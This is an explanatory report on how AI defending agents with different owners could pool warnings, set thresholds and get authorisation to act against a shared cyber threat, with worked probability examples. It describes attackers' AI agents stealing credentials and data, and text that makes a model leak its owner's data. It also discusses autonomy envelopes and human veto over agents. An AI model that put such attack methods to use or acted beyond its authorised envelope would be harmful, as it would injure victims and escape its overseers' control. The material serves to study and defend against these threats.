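# How AI systems could coordinate a response to a shared threat: thresholds, authorisation and escalation

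## What a coordinated response is and how it works

In a coordinated response, several AI systems take protective action, and what each one does depends on what the others report or do. Each system is a *defending agent*, software that watches for threats on behalf of one owner, such as a company, hospital or ministry, and can take some protective steps itself. The agents act together against a *shared threat*, a danger that can harm many separately owned systems and that none of them can stop alone. Most practical experience comes from computer security, where an attack can be over in minutes and owners already let software block traffic or isolate machines without asking first. Having agents with different owners decide together what to do is still mostly a proposal.

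### Why one owner acting alone is not enough

The owner of a network controls very little outside it. In June 2026, for example, a worm (malicious software that copies itself from victim to victim) called Miasma stole developers' credentials. According to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*, it then used the stolen accounts to republish trusted code, so the next victim received the code from a source it had good reason to trust. When a company cleaned up its own machines, that did not help other companies that had already installed the code.

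Knowing about the worm did not help much either. Microsoft's threat researchers published an analysis of Miasma on 2 June. Three days later GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, took down 73 of Microsoft's own repositories. Piracy Monitor's *Consumers aren’t the only victims* attributes the takedown to an automated abuse monitor, which took only minutes. GitHub could do this, and its customers could not, because it hosted the repositories.

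Detecting the attack is a separate problem. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that attackers have begun to split the steps of an operation between several AI models, vendors and platforms. If that continues, no single observer will have enough data to recognise the attack. They cite an intrusion into Mexican government bodies and water utilities that researchers discovered in February 2026. The attackers used both OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude, so each company presumably saw only its own share of the traffic.

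Amazon's experience in the autumn of 2026 gives some idea of how a wider view helps. For about a month from 3 October, attackers' AI agents stole keys to AI services from applications exposed on the internet. Some of their requests reached MadPot, Amazon's worldwide network of decoy systems. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that these requests contained the agents' working memory, which named hundreds of targets. Amazon then warned customers who might be affected, but cautioned that not every organisation in the records had been breached. This is a recurring problem with warnings, because the sender may know that an attacker is interested in a target without knowing whether the attacker got in.

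### From the first sign to standing down

Take 1,000 organisations that rely on one software service, each with one defending agent. The example is invented, and so is every number attached to it. An agent has three actions open to it:

- (A) block a suspicious sender for an hour;
- (B) cut its own organisation off from the service;
- (C) ask for the service to be shut for everyone.

Action A causes little disruption and ends by itself. Action B harms the agent's own organisation and anyone who depends on it. Action C harms 999 others, many of which may have seen nothing wrong. The agent can only request Action C, because the service's operator controls the shutdown.

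Now suppose that an attacker slips a poisoned update into the service. The response runs through eight steps.

1. *Detect.* An agent notices signs of a threat in its owner's systems: the update, say, is trying to read stored passwords.
2. *Warn.* The agent sends the others a warning, a message that it has seen such signs, with enough detail for them to look for the same thing.
3. *Combine warnings.* A person or a program puts the warnings together and estimates how likely it is that the threat is real. Forty warnings count for less if all forty agents run the same model and could have made the same mistake.
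4. *Compare with a threshold.* The trigger threshold is the amount of evidence or harm at which an agent takes a given action or passes the decision on. Action A needs little evidence and action C a great deal.
5. *Authorise.* Someone entitled to do so permits a defined action by a defined system, either on the spot or beforehand.
6. *Act.* The agent blocks the sender, disconnects its organisation or requests the shutdown.
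7. *Spread.* Other agents learn of the warning and of the action, and respond in turn. False alarms, meaning warnings or actions with no threat behind them, travel by the same route.
8. *Stand down.* The agents end the protective action and restore normal service.

Reaction time runs from the start of the threat until the protective action is in force, so it includes the first six steps. A quick decision at step five is of little use if detection took an hour.

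An incident on 17 November 2026 followed much of this course, with human administrators making the decisions. Attackers published a poisoned version of Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI, a public library from which programmers download Python software. The Romanian news report *Un program oficial Microsoft a fost compromis de hackeri* states that PyPI's administrators isolated the poisoned version after about 31 minutes, and that two minutes later the attackers put up another, which lasted about eight minutes. At the usual rate of downloads, the two versions could have reached some 150 installations, though nobody has confirmed the real number or identified a victim. Like action C, the removal took effect for everyone at the source, but it was far narrower because the administrators withdrew only two versions of one package and left the rest of the library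 running. The attackers' quick return is also a reason to keep a response in place after an attack first appears to have stopped.

### Who is in command, and where people come in

Three basic arrangements exist for combining the warnings and deciding on them.

In a centralised response, every agent reports to a single body, which decides for all of them. GitHub and PyPI each acted as this body on their own platforms. The central body has the most information and can act everywhere at once, but its mistakes also affect every agent, and an attacker who takes it over gains control of the whole defence.

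In a hierarchy, agents report to a coordinator for their sector or region, the coordinators report upwards, and each level decides matters within its authority. This keeps small decisions close to the people they affect, but large ones must be passed up, and each level they pass through adds to the reaction time.

When agents work as equals, they warn each other directly and each decides for its own owner, so an attacker has no single point to knock out. They can take actions A and B by themselves, but none of them can shut the service for all 1,000 organisations (action C), so they have to persuade the operator to do it.

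Designs for teams of AI agents often follow the first pattern on a small scale. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinating agent that hands subtasks to specialised agents, all of which share a short-term memory. One company can arrange this fairly easily, but a thousand owners, some of them competitors, will not readily let their agents share a memory.

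How much people take part is a separate choice, also with three degrees. People may approve each action before the agent takes it, hold a veto so that the agent goes ahead unless somebody stops it, or set limits in advance within which the agent acts without asking.

The veto predates the current wave of AI agents. CSET (a research centre at Georgetown University) and Britain's Alan Turing Institute wrote a report on autonomous cyber defence, and their requirements included the ability of human operators to redirect or terminate the system. A veto is useful only if operators have time to use it, as they do with an hour-long block but not with an action that does its damage in a second.

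*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) proposes that operators write down the system's limits in advance as an "autonomy envelope". The envelope would list the actions the system may take by itself and the equipment it must never touch. It would also set how long an automatic action may last before a person has to renew it, and what the system falls back on if its sensors fail.

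Requiring a person to approve each action may not be the most cautious of the three degrees in practice. Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, quoted in Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk" because the automated system itself often decides when to ask for the review. The organisations in the example could also mix the degrees, setting limits in advance for A, allowing a veto for B and requiring a person's approval for C.

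### What exists now

Yazdinejad and colleagues, writing in July 2026, sort automated defence into three levels. Current systems are rule-based. They detect a known pattern and run a playbook, a fixed list of steps that somebody wrote beforehand. Emerging systems are adaptive, so they vary their response to suit the context, within tight constraints. At the third level, fully agentic defence, a system selects its own response with no person approving it at the time. The researchers call this level "largely conceptual or early stage".

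The levels differ in who chooses, not in speed, since a playbook can also isolate a machine in milliseconds. A rule that blocks any sender after fifty failed logins belongs to the first level, because a person chose the action when writing the rule. A system that raises or lowers that limit of fifty with the day's traffic belongs to the second. At the third level, the agent would judge whether the situation calls for A, B, C or nothing.

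Products have continued to develop since July. *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) describes an agentic system that turns one published article about a threat into checks for exposure, detection rules and a ranked set of fixes. This is a vendor's account of its own product. The tasks it names are mostly preparation, which is easier to hand over to an AI system than containing an attack in progress.

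These levels describe what a single system may do. The links between owners are less developed. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend a standard format for security alerts about AI agents and a global body called the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, modelled on the existing Global Signal Exchange. Model providers and cloud platforms would send it signs of attack and use it to coordinate the disruption of attackers. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe a scheme in which neighbouring grid operators would notify each other when an automatic action might affect them. Both the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange and the grid scheme are still designs.

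### The governance latency gap

The argument for giving agents more room rests on what Yazdinejad and colleagues call the *governance latency gap*. The gap arises when a system can only operate safely by acting faster than human judgement, authorisation or accountability procedures allow. Their example is an electricity grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, while the regulatory procedure takes minutes or longer. One can write the idea as a comparison of times:

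*detection + warning + approval + action > time until harm*

The left-hand side is the reaction time. A gap, in the paper's sense, exists when the reaction time is too long with the approval step but short enough without it. If detection alone takes longer than the harm takes to occur, authorising the action in advance gains nothing, and the money would be better spent on improving the sensors.

The grid scenario is a stylised example, not a measurement. According to the paper, automatic actions in current practice would stay at the network level, and a person would have to authorise changing the logic of protective relays or switching physical equipment.

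Measured times come from attacks on cloud services. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, a freely available framework in which AI agents plan and carry out a break-in once an operator has set the goal. In one case, the agent found a leaked application password on GitHub, signed in with it and, five minutes after starting its search, began to take data from Azure Key Vault, a cloud service for storing digital secrets. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) reports that a batch of requests failed because the agent had used the wrong version of the interface, and that the agent corrected the mistake about 28 seconds later without human help. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that five minutes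 is the time of one observed case, not an average.

Microsoft published a comparable case on 1 December. Intruders at an internet provider queried customer records seven minutes after the first detected activity, and within 13 minutes they had planted tools on three more servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data* reports Microsoft's view that AI assisted parts of the operation, but that the evidence does not establish complete autonomy. A Chinese state-aligned group using ARTEX took longer, needing just under three hours to gain privileged access, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The same article quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that such tools "trade stealth for speed". Their heavy traffic makes them easier to detect, which shortens the time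 to detection, though a quieter tool would remove that advantage.

A security team that aims to acknowledge every alert within five minutes could meet its target and still start work after the data had gone. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* therefore concludes that faster reaction is the wrong remedy, and that a service should refuse any request nobody has authorised, before anyone establishes that an attack is under way. This approach has some merit. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes another intrusion, in which an attacker made more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes. Locks that the owner had set beforehand blocked some of the destructive operations, but most of the targeted accounts were still lost. In the five-minute case, the agent held a valid password, so the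 service had no grounds to refuse anything the application was entitled to do.

All these times describe a single intrusion. A coordinated response depends at least as much on how quickly the attacker moves from one owner to the next. Suppose the attacker in the invented example needs five minutes per organisation and works on ten at a time. The first victim's agent takes 20 minutes to detect the theft and warn the others, which immediately block the sender. By then 40 organisations have lost data and 960 have not. Without the warning, each organisation would take 20 minutes to detect a theft that takes five, so all 1,000 would lose data. If the attacker strikes all 1,000 at once, the thefts are finished in five minutes and the warning comes too late to prevent any of them.

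Some real campaigns leave time for a warning to spread, while others hit many targets at once. The operators behind one campaign that Amazon uncovered told their agents to work through a fixed sequence of countries, which gives those later in the sequence time to prepare. Google's researchers described attackers who went from one compromised cloud resource to a mass theft of credentials in under six hours, as ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that they took thousands of credentials belonging to third parties. Six hours is long enough to circulate a warning and for people to approve much of the response. But in September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it assessed to be Chinese and state-sponsored, using its Claude Code agent against about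 thirty organisations simultaneously, with AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect more simultaneous attacks, because processing power may soon be the main limit on how many targets an attacker can pursue at the same time.

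## Combining warnings from many systems

Each of the 1,000 agents in the invented example makes mistakes. When one warns that the new update is reading stored passwords, the other 999 have to decide how far to believe it, and most of them may have seen no evidence themselves. Their decision depends largely on what the warning contains.

### What an agent can send

A verdict ("attack" or "no attack") is the shortest possible warning. It uses very little bandwidth and reveals almost nothing about the sender's customers, but the recipient cannot check it and can judge it only by the sender's record. A probability is nearly as short and more informative, since the recipient can treat a 30 per cent suspicion differently from a 95 per cent one. But it is just as hard to check, and a habitually overconfident agent will mislead everyone who accepts its numbers without adjusting them.

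Raw evidence, such as the suspicious file or a log of the connections it made, lets the recipient reach its own conclusion. It is also the bulkiest and most revealing thing to send, because logs contain the names of users and machines and sometimes their passwords. A hospital, for example, may not be allowed to share them. Removing the sensitive parts leaves the recipient with less to check. One compromise is to send every member a verdict and send the evidence only to those who ask for it.

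Two open standards already cover much of what systems need to share warnings. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a machine-readable format for describing threats, and TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a protocol for delivering those descriptions over the web. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, developed the first versions. OASIS, an industry standards body, took them over in 2015 and approved version 2.1 of both as standards in June 2021. No successor had replaced them by 2025.

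STIX has a place for all three kinds of content. A sender can attach observed data (the raw evidence), an indicator (a pattern to look for, such as a file's fingerprint or a network address) and a confidence figure from 0 to 100. Another organisation can add a sighting, which records that it saw the same thing, or an opinion on a five-step scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. But nothing ties the confidence figure to a false alarm rate, so an 80 from one sender may be less reliable than a 60 from another. An indicator also has no standard field for the AI model that produced it, which matters a great deal once many owners use the same model. The alert format for AI agents that Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend could add this field.

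TAXII recipients fetch new material from a server. Version 2.1 reserves a place for pushing messages to subscribers but does not define how that would work, so an agent that checks the server once an hour may learn of a threat an hour late.

### How much agreement proves

Suppose that an attack is under way in one hour out of 10,000. Each agent detects it with probability 0.99, and in an hour without an attack raises a false alarm with probability 0.01. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

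*odds of an attack after the warnings = odds before × likelihood ratio of each warning*

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a warning is during an attack than at other times. Here it is 0.99 divided by 0.01, or 99. The odds of an attack before any warning are 1 to 9,999.

- If one agent is asked and warns, the odds become 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1 per cent.
- If two are asked and both warn, the odds are 9,801 to 9,999, just under 50 per cent.
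- If three are asked and all three warn, the odds are 970,299 to 9,999, about 99 per cent.

The first result is low, even though the agent is right 99 times out of 100, because over 10,000 hours it will raise about 100 false alarms and catch at most one attack. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that for this reason the false alarm rate limits the performance of an intrusion detector. Raising the detection rate from 0.99 to 1 would barely change the first result, but cutting the false alarm rate from 0.01 to 0.001 would raise it to about 9 per cent.

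The rule also implies that it is safer for an agent to send a likelihood ratio than a probability. If two agents each send a probability of 1 per cent, a recipient who averages them gets 1 per cent, when the right answer is nearly 50 per cent. Each agent has already allowed for the rarity of attacks, and the recipient must make that allowance only once. It is also safer for each agent to base its ratio only on what it saw for itself. If agent B has already raised its estimate because of agent A's warning, a recipient who multiplies the two ratios counts A's evidence twice.

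All of this assumes that somebody chose the three agents before knowing their answers. A network of 1,000 agents produces about ten false alarms an hour, and more than 99 per cent of hours without an attack bring at least three. Three warnings from anywhere in the network are therefore weak evidence of an attack. If the poisoned update had reached every organisation, about 990 agents would be warning, so only three warnings would be good evidence against an attack on that scale. They might still be the first signs of an attack on three organisations, but the count alone is not enough to distinguish them from the usual false alarms. Agents also need to report when they have looked and found nothing, because otherwise there is no way to tell a quiet agent from one that is switched off.

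In *Efficient quarantining of scanning worms*, Ganesh, Gunawardena and colleagues designed a way for computers to pool evidence of a worm. A scanning worm finds victims by trying addresses at random, and many of its attempts fail. Each computer keeps a running score, the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, for how closely its failed connections resemble a worm's. A computer working alone goes into quarantine when its score passes a fixed limit. In the pooled version, the computers also estimate what fraction of them is infected, and the limit falls for all of them as that fraction rises, so behaviour that would be allowed on a normal day can lead to quarantine during an outbreak. The exchange uses little bandwidth and reveals little private information, because each group of computers can report only its size and the sum of its members' estimated probabilities of infection.

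One simulation tested the pooling of evidence from many computers, using nine days of traffic from a corporate site of about 500 machines and a worm that found a victim on a quarter of its attempts. The worm was hardest to catch when it was slow, making one attempt every 100 seconds. Without pooling, the computers stopped this slow worm within 30 minutes in 40 per cent of the runs. In the other runs, it had infected 34 machines on average by then. With pooling, every infected machine was in quarantine within 30 minutes in every run. The calculation assumes that, given which machines are infected, each machine's failed connections are independent of the others'. A network fault that made every machine's connections fail at once would break that assumption, and the pooled evidence would wrongly indicate an outbreak.

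### When agents make the same mistake

Now suppose all the agents share a tenth of their false alarms, for example because a harmless new program looks like malware to every one of them. Each agent's false alarm rate is still 0.01 an hour, but each hour there is a 0.001 probability that they all raise a false alarm together. In 10,000 hours there will be about ten of these shared false alarms and one attack. Three agents almost never raise separate false alarms in the same hour (the chance is below one in a million), so when three agree, the cause is nearly always the attack or one of the ten shared false alarms, and the probability of an attack is about 9 per cent.

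| Agents asked, all of which warn | No shared false alarms | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 49% | 33% | 8% |
| Three | 99% | 49% | 9% |

These figures assume that the agents miss threats independently. In the last column, asking more agents does not help, because anything that causes a false alarm in three of them also causes one in the other 997. Even when only one false alarm in a hundred is shared, three agreeing warnings do not settle whether the threat is real.

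Owners who use the same AI model are likely to be in this position. Lazer and colleagues describe agentic systems as a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) with memory and tools added, and they list commercial assistants, such as Microsoft Security Copilot, that already support incident response. If 400 of the 1,000 organisations bought one such product, a mistake in its model could produce 400 warnings that together deserved little more weight than one. A lack of warnings from these agents would also be weak evidence that there was no attack, since an attacker who got past one of them would probably get past the rest.

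A pool could group its members by model, count each group roughly once and look for agreement between groups. This would only partly help, because different models may have learned from the same threat reports or apply the same published detection rules. The figure of a tenth is invented, but an operator could measure the real one by giving several agents the same harmless traffic and counting how often they raise the alarm together.

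### Checking a warning against what others have seen

Anagnostakis, Greenwald and colleagues argued in *A Cooperative Immunization System for an Untrusting Internet* that it is unreasonable to trust any particular member of the network during an attack. They proposed an algorithm called COVERAGE, in which members test each report against their own observations and those of other members picked at random. The random choice matters because a few malicious members can flood the network with messages but cannot make others consult them.

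Their later paper, *COVERAGE*, gives an example of the test. Someone reports that a virus is attacking 25 per cent of the internet. An agent that doubts this asks 20 others at random whether they have seen an attack directly. If the report is true, there is an 80 per cent chance that between three and seven of them will say yes, and about a 0.3 per cent chance that none will. A number outside the range of three to seven casts doubt on the report.

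Agents give most weight to what they have seen themselves, then to what the agents they asked have seen, then to those agents' estimates of the wider situation. Reports from agents that made contact unasked come last. From the results, each agent estimates the fraction *p* of the network that is under attack and the growth rate *α* per time step. It then calculates how many steps the virus needs to reach everyone:

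*steps to reach everyone = −log p / log(1 + α)*

If a virus has infected 1 per cent of the network and grows by 10 per cent a step, it will take about 48 steps to infect the whole network. Checking traffic for a virus uses computing power, so agents look for the fastest-spreading viruses first and stop when they reach their capacity.

The designers tested COVERAGE in a simulation of 100,000 routers, each serving eight computers. In the run they describe in detail, the virus infected roughly 10 per cent of the computers before about 75 per cent of the network began filtering and stopped it. They also compared COVERAGE with an earlier scheme, in which each router passes warnings to a fixed set of "friends" once it has received enough of them. Under the earlier scheme, malicious members sending two false alarms a minute could set off filtering across a large part of the network. Far fewer routers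 reacted under COVERAGE, even when each malicious member sent 20 a minute. The designers accepted a slower reaction to fast worms in exchange for this resistance to false alarms.

False reports still did some harm. When 4 per cent of members were malicious, a real virus infected about twice as many computers at its peak as when none were, and at 10 per cent the number roughly doubled again. These results come from simplified viruses in a simulated network, so the comparison between the two schemes is more informative than the absolute numbers.

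Random questioning works for widespread threats. If an attack has reached only three of the 1,000 organisations, a random sample of 20 will miss all three about 94 per cent of the time, making a true warning look false. Random questioning also does not protect against shared errors, because 20 agents that run the same model can all confirm the same mistake.

### Warnings that a recipient can verify

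Some warnings need no confirmation from other systems. In *Vigilante*, Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues (2005) designed *self-certifying alerts*, which contain everything a recipient needs to reproduce an attack safely. An alert identifies the vulnerable program, the kind of flaw, the exact messages that exploit it, and where in those messages an attacker's instructions would go.

The recipient keeps a copy of the program in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the real system. It replaces the attacker's instructions with a call to a harmless test function and sends the messages to the copy. If the test function runs, an attacker could have taken control in the same way, so the recipient generates a filter that blocks such messages. The recipient does not need to trust the sender, because the test cannot succeed on a program without the flaw. Senders run the same test before sending an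 alert, which removes their detectors' false alarms.

Costa and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on three real worms. The alert for Slammer, which had infected about 75,000 database servers in 2003, was 457 bytes, and a recipient could verify it in 10 milliseconds. The largest of the three alerts, for CodeRed, was under 4,000 bytes and took 75 milliseconds to verify. In simulations of a whole network where one in every 1,000 vulnerable machines acted as a detector, each worm infected less than 5 per cent of the others, even while infected machines flooded the network with fake alerts.

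A successful test confirms an alert, but an alert can be valid even if the test fails. The prototype could miss attacks that depended on the precise timing of events inside the program, or on data that the program converted before using it. A machine that does not run the vulnerable program, or has it set up differently, may also be unable to confirm a valid alert. The alert gives every recipient, including any dishonest one, instructions for exploiting the flaw. A successful test also shows only that an attack is possible, not that one is under way. That is enough to justify a narrow filter, but hardly enough to justify closing the service to all 1,000 organisations.

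This approach would work for some AI agents' warnings. An agent that discovers a flaw in a program can send the input that triggers it. Any recipient can install the poisoned update in a sandbox full of decoy passwords and see whether it reads them, although malware that recognises a sandbox may hide its malicious behaviour there. A warning that a certain text makes an AI model leak its owner's data is harder to check. The recipient can try the text, but the model may respond differently each time, so the test gives a success rate rather than a proof.

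This method cannot check warnings about identity or intent. Replaying the requests from the five-minute Azure theft, for instance, would show only that the stolen password worked. Nor can the method check a warning that some traffic looks like preparation for an attack, or that one group is behind two intrusions. An AI agent may be good at such judgements, but other members can weigh them only by its record and by what other agents have seen.

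### Members that send false reports

A compromised member can invent warnings or stay silent during an attack. Under COVERAGE, it can also falsely claim to be watching for a virus, so that honest members conclude that enough others are watching and stop looking. The designers' remedy is to keep enough extra members on watch to make up for the largest share of liars they expect.

A pool that multiplies likelihood ratios is especially vulnerable to a single extreme report. In the running example, one member that reports a ratio of 1,000,000 can by itself raise the probability of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 99 per cent. The obvious protection is to cap the weight of any single report. Ganesh and colleagues propose a scheme in which no computer can count for more than one infected machine in the pooled estimate. However, the scheme does not verify the scores, and whoever adds up a group's total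 could misreport it.

Per-participant caps do not stop an attacker who joins under many names. Vigilante's network therefore admits only machines with a certificate from a trusted authority. The authority also assigns each machine a random identity, so an attacker cannot choose its neighbours in the network.

Asking agents at random limits the damage that compromised agents can do, as long as most are honest. Suppose ten of the 1,000 agents are compromised and always warn. If three agents picked at random all warn, the probability of an attack is still about 92 per cent. With 100 compromised agents, it falls to about 7 per cent. If the pool accepts warnings from anyone who volunteers, three compromised agents are enough to fake agreement.

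Kannan, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Analyzing Cooperative Containment of Fast Scanning Worms*, found a similar limit in a model of 100,000 firewalls, each guarding one network. A firewall starts to filter traffic only when a set number of different firewalls have reported infections. Each can report only its own network's infection, and recipients check where the report came from, so no firewall can accuse another. A group of liars smaller than the set number cannot cause a false alarm. (Anagnostakis and colleagues describe the malicious firewalls in this model as merely silent, but the model does allow for false alarms.)

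Requiring more warnings before a firewall acts gives better protection against false ones, but it also delays honest firewalls. When Kannan and colleagues raised the requirement from 100 warnings to 1,000, the share of vulnerable networks that escaped infection fell by as much as 30 per cent, a larger effect than any other setting had. They concluded that cooperation can withstand 100 to 1,000 malicious firewalls, at most 1 per cent of the total, but not large-scale collusion, such as when the worm infects the firewalls themselves. In a network of 1,000 organisations, a 1 per cent limit would be ten organisations. If 400 of them ran the same AI model, an attacker who learned to manipulate that model could exceed the limit with a single technique.

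## Setting the threshold for action

Once the agents have combined their warnings, they have a probability that the threat is real. What they should do also depends on the downsides of each action and how much loss it would prevent.

### Weighing the cost against the loss

Suppose an action costs *C* whether or not the threat is real, and averts a loss of *L* if it is. An agent that acts pays *C*. An agent that does nothing can expect to lose *pL* on average, where *p* is the probability of the threat. Acting is therefore cheaper when *pL* is greater than *C*:

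*act when p > C / L*

Weather forecasting has long used this rule. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI forecasting system, traces it to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. People with different ratios should respond differently to the same forecast. If there is a 15 per cent chance of a storm, someone with a ratio of 10 per cent should prepare and someone with a ratio of 30 per cent should not.

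*L* is the loss that the action averts, which may be less than the whole loss. If disconnecting costs 100 but averts only 600 of the 1,000 at stake, the threshold is 100/600, or about 17 per cent. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives an equivalent formula for actions that only reduce the damage. Similarly, if an agent has already averted most of the loss with a lower-cost action, such as blocking the sender, disconnecting can avert only the remainder, so its threshold is higher.

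The three actions in the invented example might have these costs, in arbitrary units:

| Action | Cost | Loss averted | Threshold | Agreeing warnings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: block a sender for an hour | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | One |
| B: disconnect one organisation | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | Two |
| C: shut the service for everyone | 480,000 | 600,000 | 80% | Three |

Action C costs 480 per organisation, more than action B, because everyone loses the service at once and nobody can cover for anyone else. The last column uses the probabilities calculated earlier for agents that make independent mistakes: about 1 per cent after one warning, 49 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three. If the agents share 1 per cent of their false alarms, three warnings justify B but not C. If they share 10 per cent, agreement alone never justifies B or C.

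A single threshold for all three actions would be expensive. With a threshold of 10 per cent, two warnings would be enough to shut down the service, at a cost of 480,000 to avert an expected loss of 297,000. With a threshold of 80 per cent, an agent with two warnings would stay connected, accepting an expected loss of 495 to save 100. It would also ignore a single warning, although blocking the sender costs 1 and averts an expected loss of about 10.

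Without a warning, the agent can only compare *C/L* with the base rate, the ordinary frequency of attacks. *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) makes the same comparison for heatwaves. In the example, the base rate is 0.01 per cent, below all three thresholds. A protective measure with a threshold below the base rate, such as a lock against deleting backups, should stay on all the time.

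### The price of waiting

An agent can usually wait for more evidence, but the rule covers only the choice between acting now and never acting. Waiting makes a false alarm less likely but gives a real attacker more time.

The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in the 1950s, makes this trade-off precise. The agent keeps a running score that starts at zero. After each observation it adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so evidence of an attack raises the score and evidence of normal behaviour lowers it. If the score falls below zero, the agent resets it to zero. When the score reaches a threshold *h*, the agent raises the alarm. In normal conditions the score stays near zero, and during an attack it climbs by an average of *D* per observation, where *D* measures how different the attack looks from ordinary traffic. *Ultimate limits for quickest quantum change-point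 detection* (2022) gives the approximate results for the standard test:

*detection delay ≈ h / D*

*time between false alarms ≈ eʰ*

The delay grows in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. The paper illustrates this with thresholds of 6 and 22, for an agent that makes one observation a second when *D* is 0.1. At a threshold of 6, the agent detects an attack in about a minute but raises a false alarm about every seven minutes. At 22, detection takes 220 seconds, and false alarms are more than a century apart.

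The best threshold also depends on how quickly an attack does damage. Say that a theft costs 1,000 units spread evenly over five minutes, that one occurs every 10,000 hours, and that each false alarm costs 100 because the agent disconnects its organisation. The total cost per attack is then:

*loss per second × h / D + cost of a false alarm × seconds between attacks × e⁻ʰ*

| Threshold | Detection delay | Loss during the delay | Cost of false alarms | Total |
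|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 seconds | 200 | 8.9 million | 8.9 million |
| 18.5 | 185 seconds | 617 | 33 | 650 |
| 22 | 220 seconds | 733 | 1 | 734 |

The total loss is lowest at a threshold of about 18.5. A somewhat higher threshold adds little to the loss, but a far lower one is ruinous. Even if the loss per second were ten times as high, the best threshold would fall by only 2.3, making detection 23 seconds faster.

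At the best threshold, the thief still gets more than half the data. A better test would not help much. *Q-TRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on quantum communication, gives a lower limit on the delay for any test with a given time between false alarms. The cumulative-sum test comes close to that limit when false alarms are rare. Detecting the attack sooner therefore requires more information per second, which other agents can provide. If ten agents each see the same attack through independent evidence, their combined score rises ten times as fast and reaches 18.5 in under 20 seconds. The gain would be much smaller if the agents made the same mistakes.

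A large network also needs a higher threshold. If 1,000 agents work separately and each raises a false alarm once in 114 years, the network has one about every six weeks. Raising each agent's threshold by 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) would bring the network's rate back down to one in 114 years, but add another 69 seconds of delay. *High Probability Latency Sequential Change Detection over an Unknown Finite Horizon* (2024) notes that with a fixed threshold, a false alarm also becomes all but certain over a long enough run. It proposes raising the threshold slowly, with the logarithm of the time elapsed.

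These calculations assume that the agent knows what an attack looks like. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) adapts the test for cases where that knowledge is only approximate, and the time between false alarms still grows at least exponentially with the threshold.

As its score climbs, an agent can block the suspicious sender at the first warning and wait for stronger evidence before disconnecting. Blocking the sender incurs a loss of 1.

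### Actions that cannot be undone

Waiting is more valuable when the action is irreversible. In a variant of the example, disconnecting only contains an infection, and removing it means wiping the organisation's servers at a cost of 300. The basic rule would allow wiping at a probability of 30 per cent, since it averts a loss of 1,000. But the agent could disconnect for 100, investigate for an hour, and wipe the servers only if the infection proved real. The expected cost of this plan is 100 + 300*p*, which is less than the 300 for wiping at once if *p* is below 67 per cent. The option of waiting safely therefore more than doubles the threshold for wiping at once. If wiping cost 500, the threshold would rise from 50 to 80 per cent.

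This advantage depends on the investigation giving a clear answer and on the disconnection containing the infection. If the malware is already destroying data on the servers, waiting an hour may itself cause irreversible loss.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) builds a similar idea into its *delegation envelope*, the set of actions that an AI agent may take without asking. Each action has a severity score *R*, and the agent may take it only if the probability that it is authorised is at least *α(R)*, a threshold that never falls as severity rises. In one example, an agent may isolate a computer but not delete its data.

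The probability in the rule is the probability that four conditions all hold: the agent has understood the task, is relying on admissible evidence, is following a permitted procedure and has the authority to act. This is different from the probability that a threat is real, so an agent could be 99 per cent sure of an attack and still have no permission to shut down the service.

The two rules can also conflict. If closing the service averted 9.6 million units of loss instead of 600,000, the cost-loss threshold would fall from 80 to 5 per cent, but the action would be just as severe. It could be reasonable to require an agent to pass both tests, one for whether the action is worthwhile and one for whether it is permitted. Armesto and Kolb present a conceptual framework, with no experiment and no proposed values for *α*.

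### How recent systems choose their thresholds

AgenticCyber, a prototype built on Google's Gemini models, uses a single threshold to decide when to respond (Roy, 2025). Separate agents examine cloud logs, surveillance video and sound recordings, and each gives a threat score between 0 and 1. A coordinating agent takes a weighted average of the scores. If the average is above 0.7, another agent chooses a response, ranging from making a log entry to reconfiguring a firewall.

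Roy calls the threshold adaptive but sets it at 0.7, without explaining the choice or reporting results for other values. The system correctly classified 96.8 per cent of cases in tests that included 15,000 constructed scenarios. That figure is little help in estimating how often a score above 0.7 would be a false alarm in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare.

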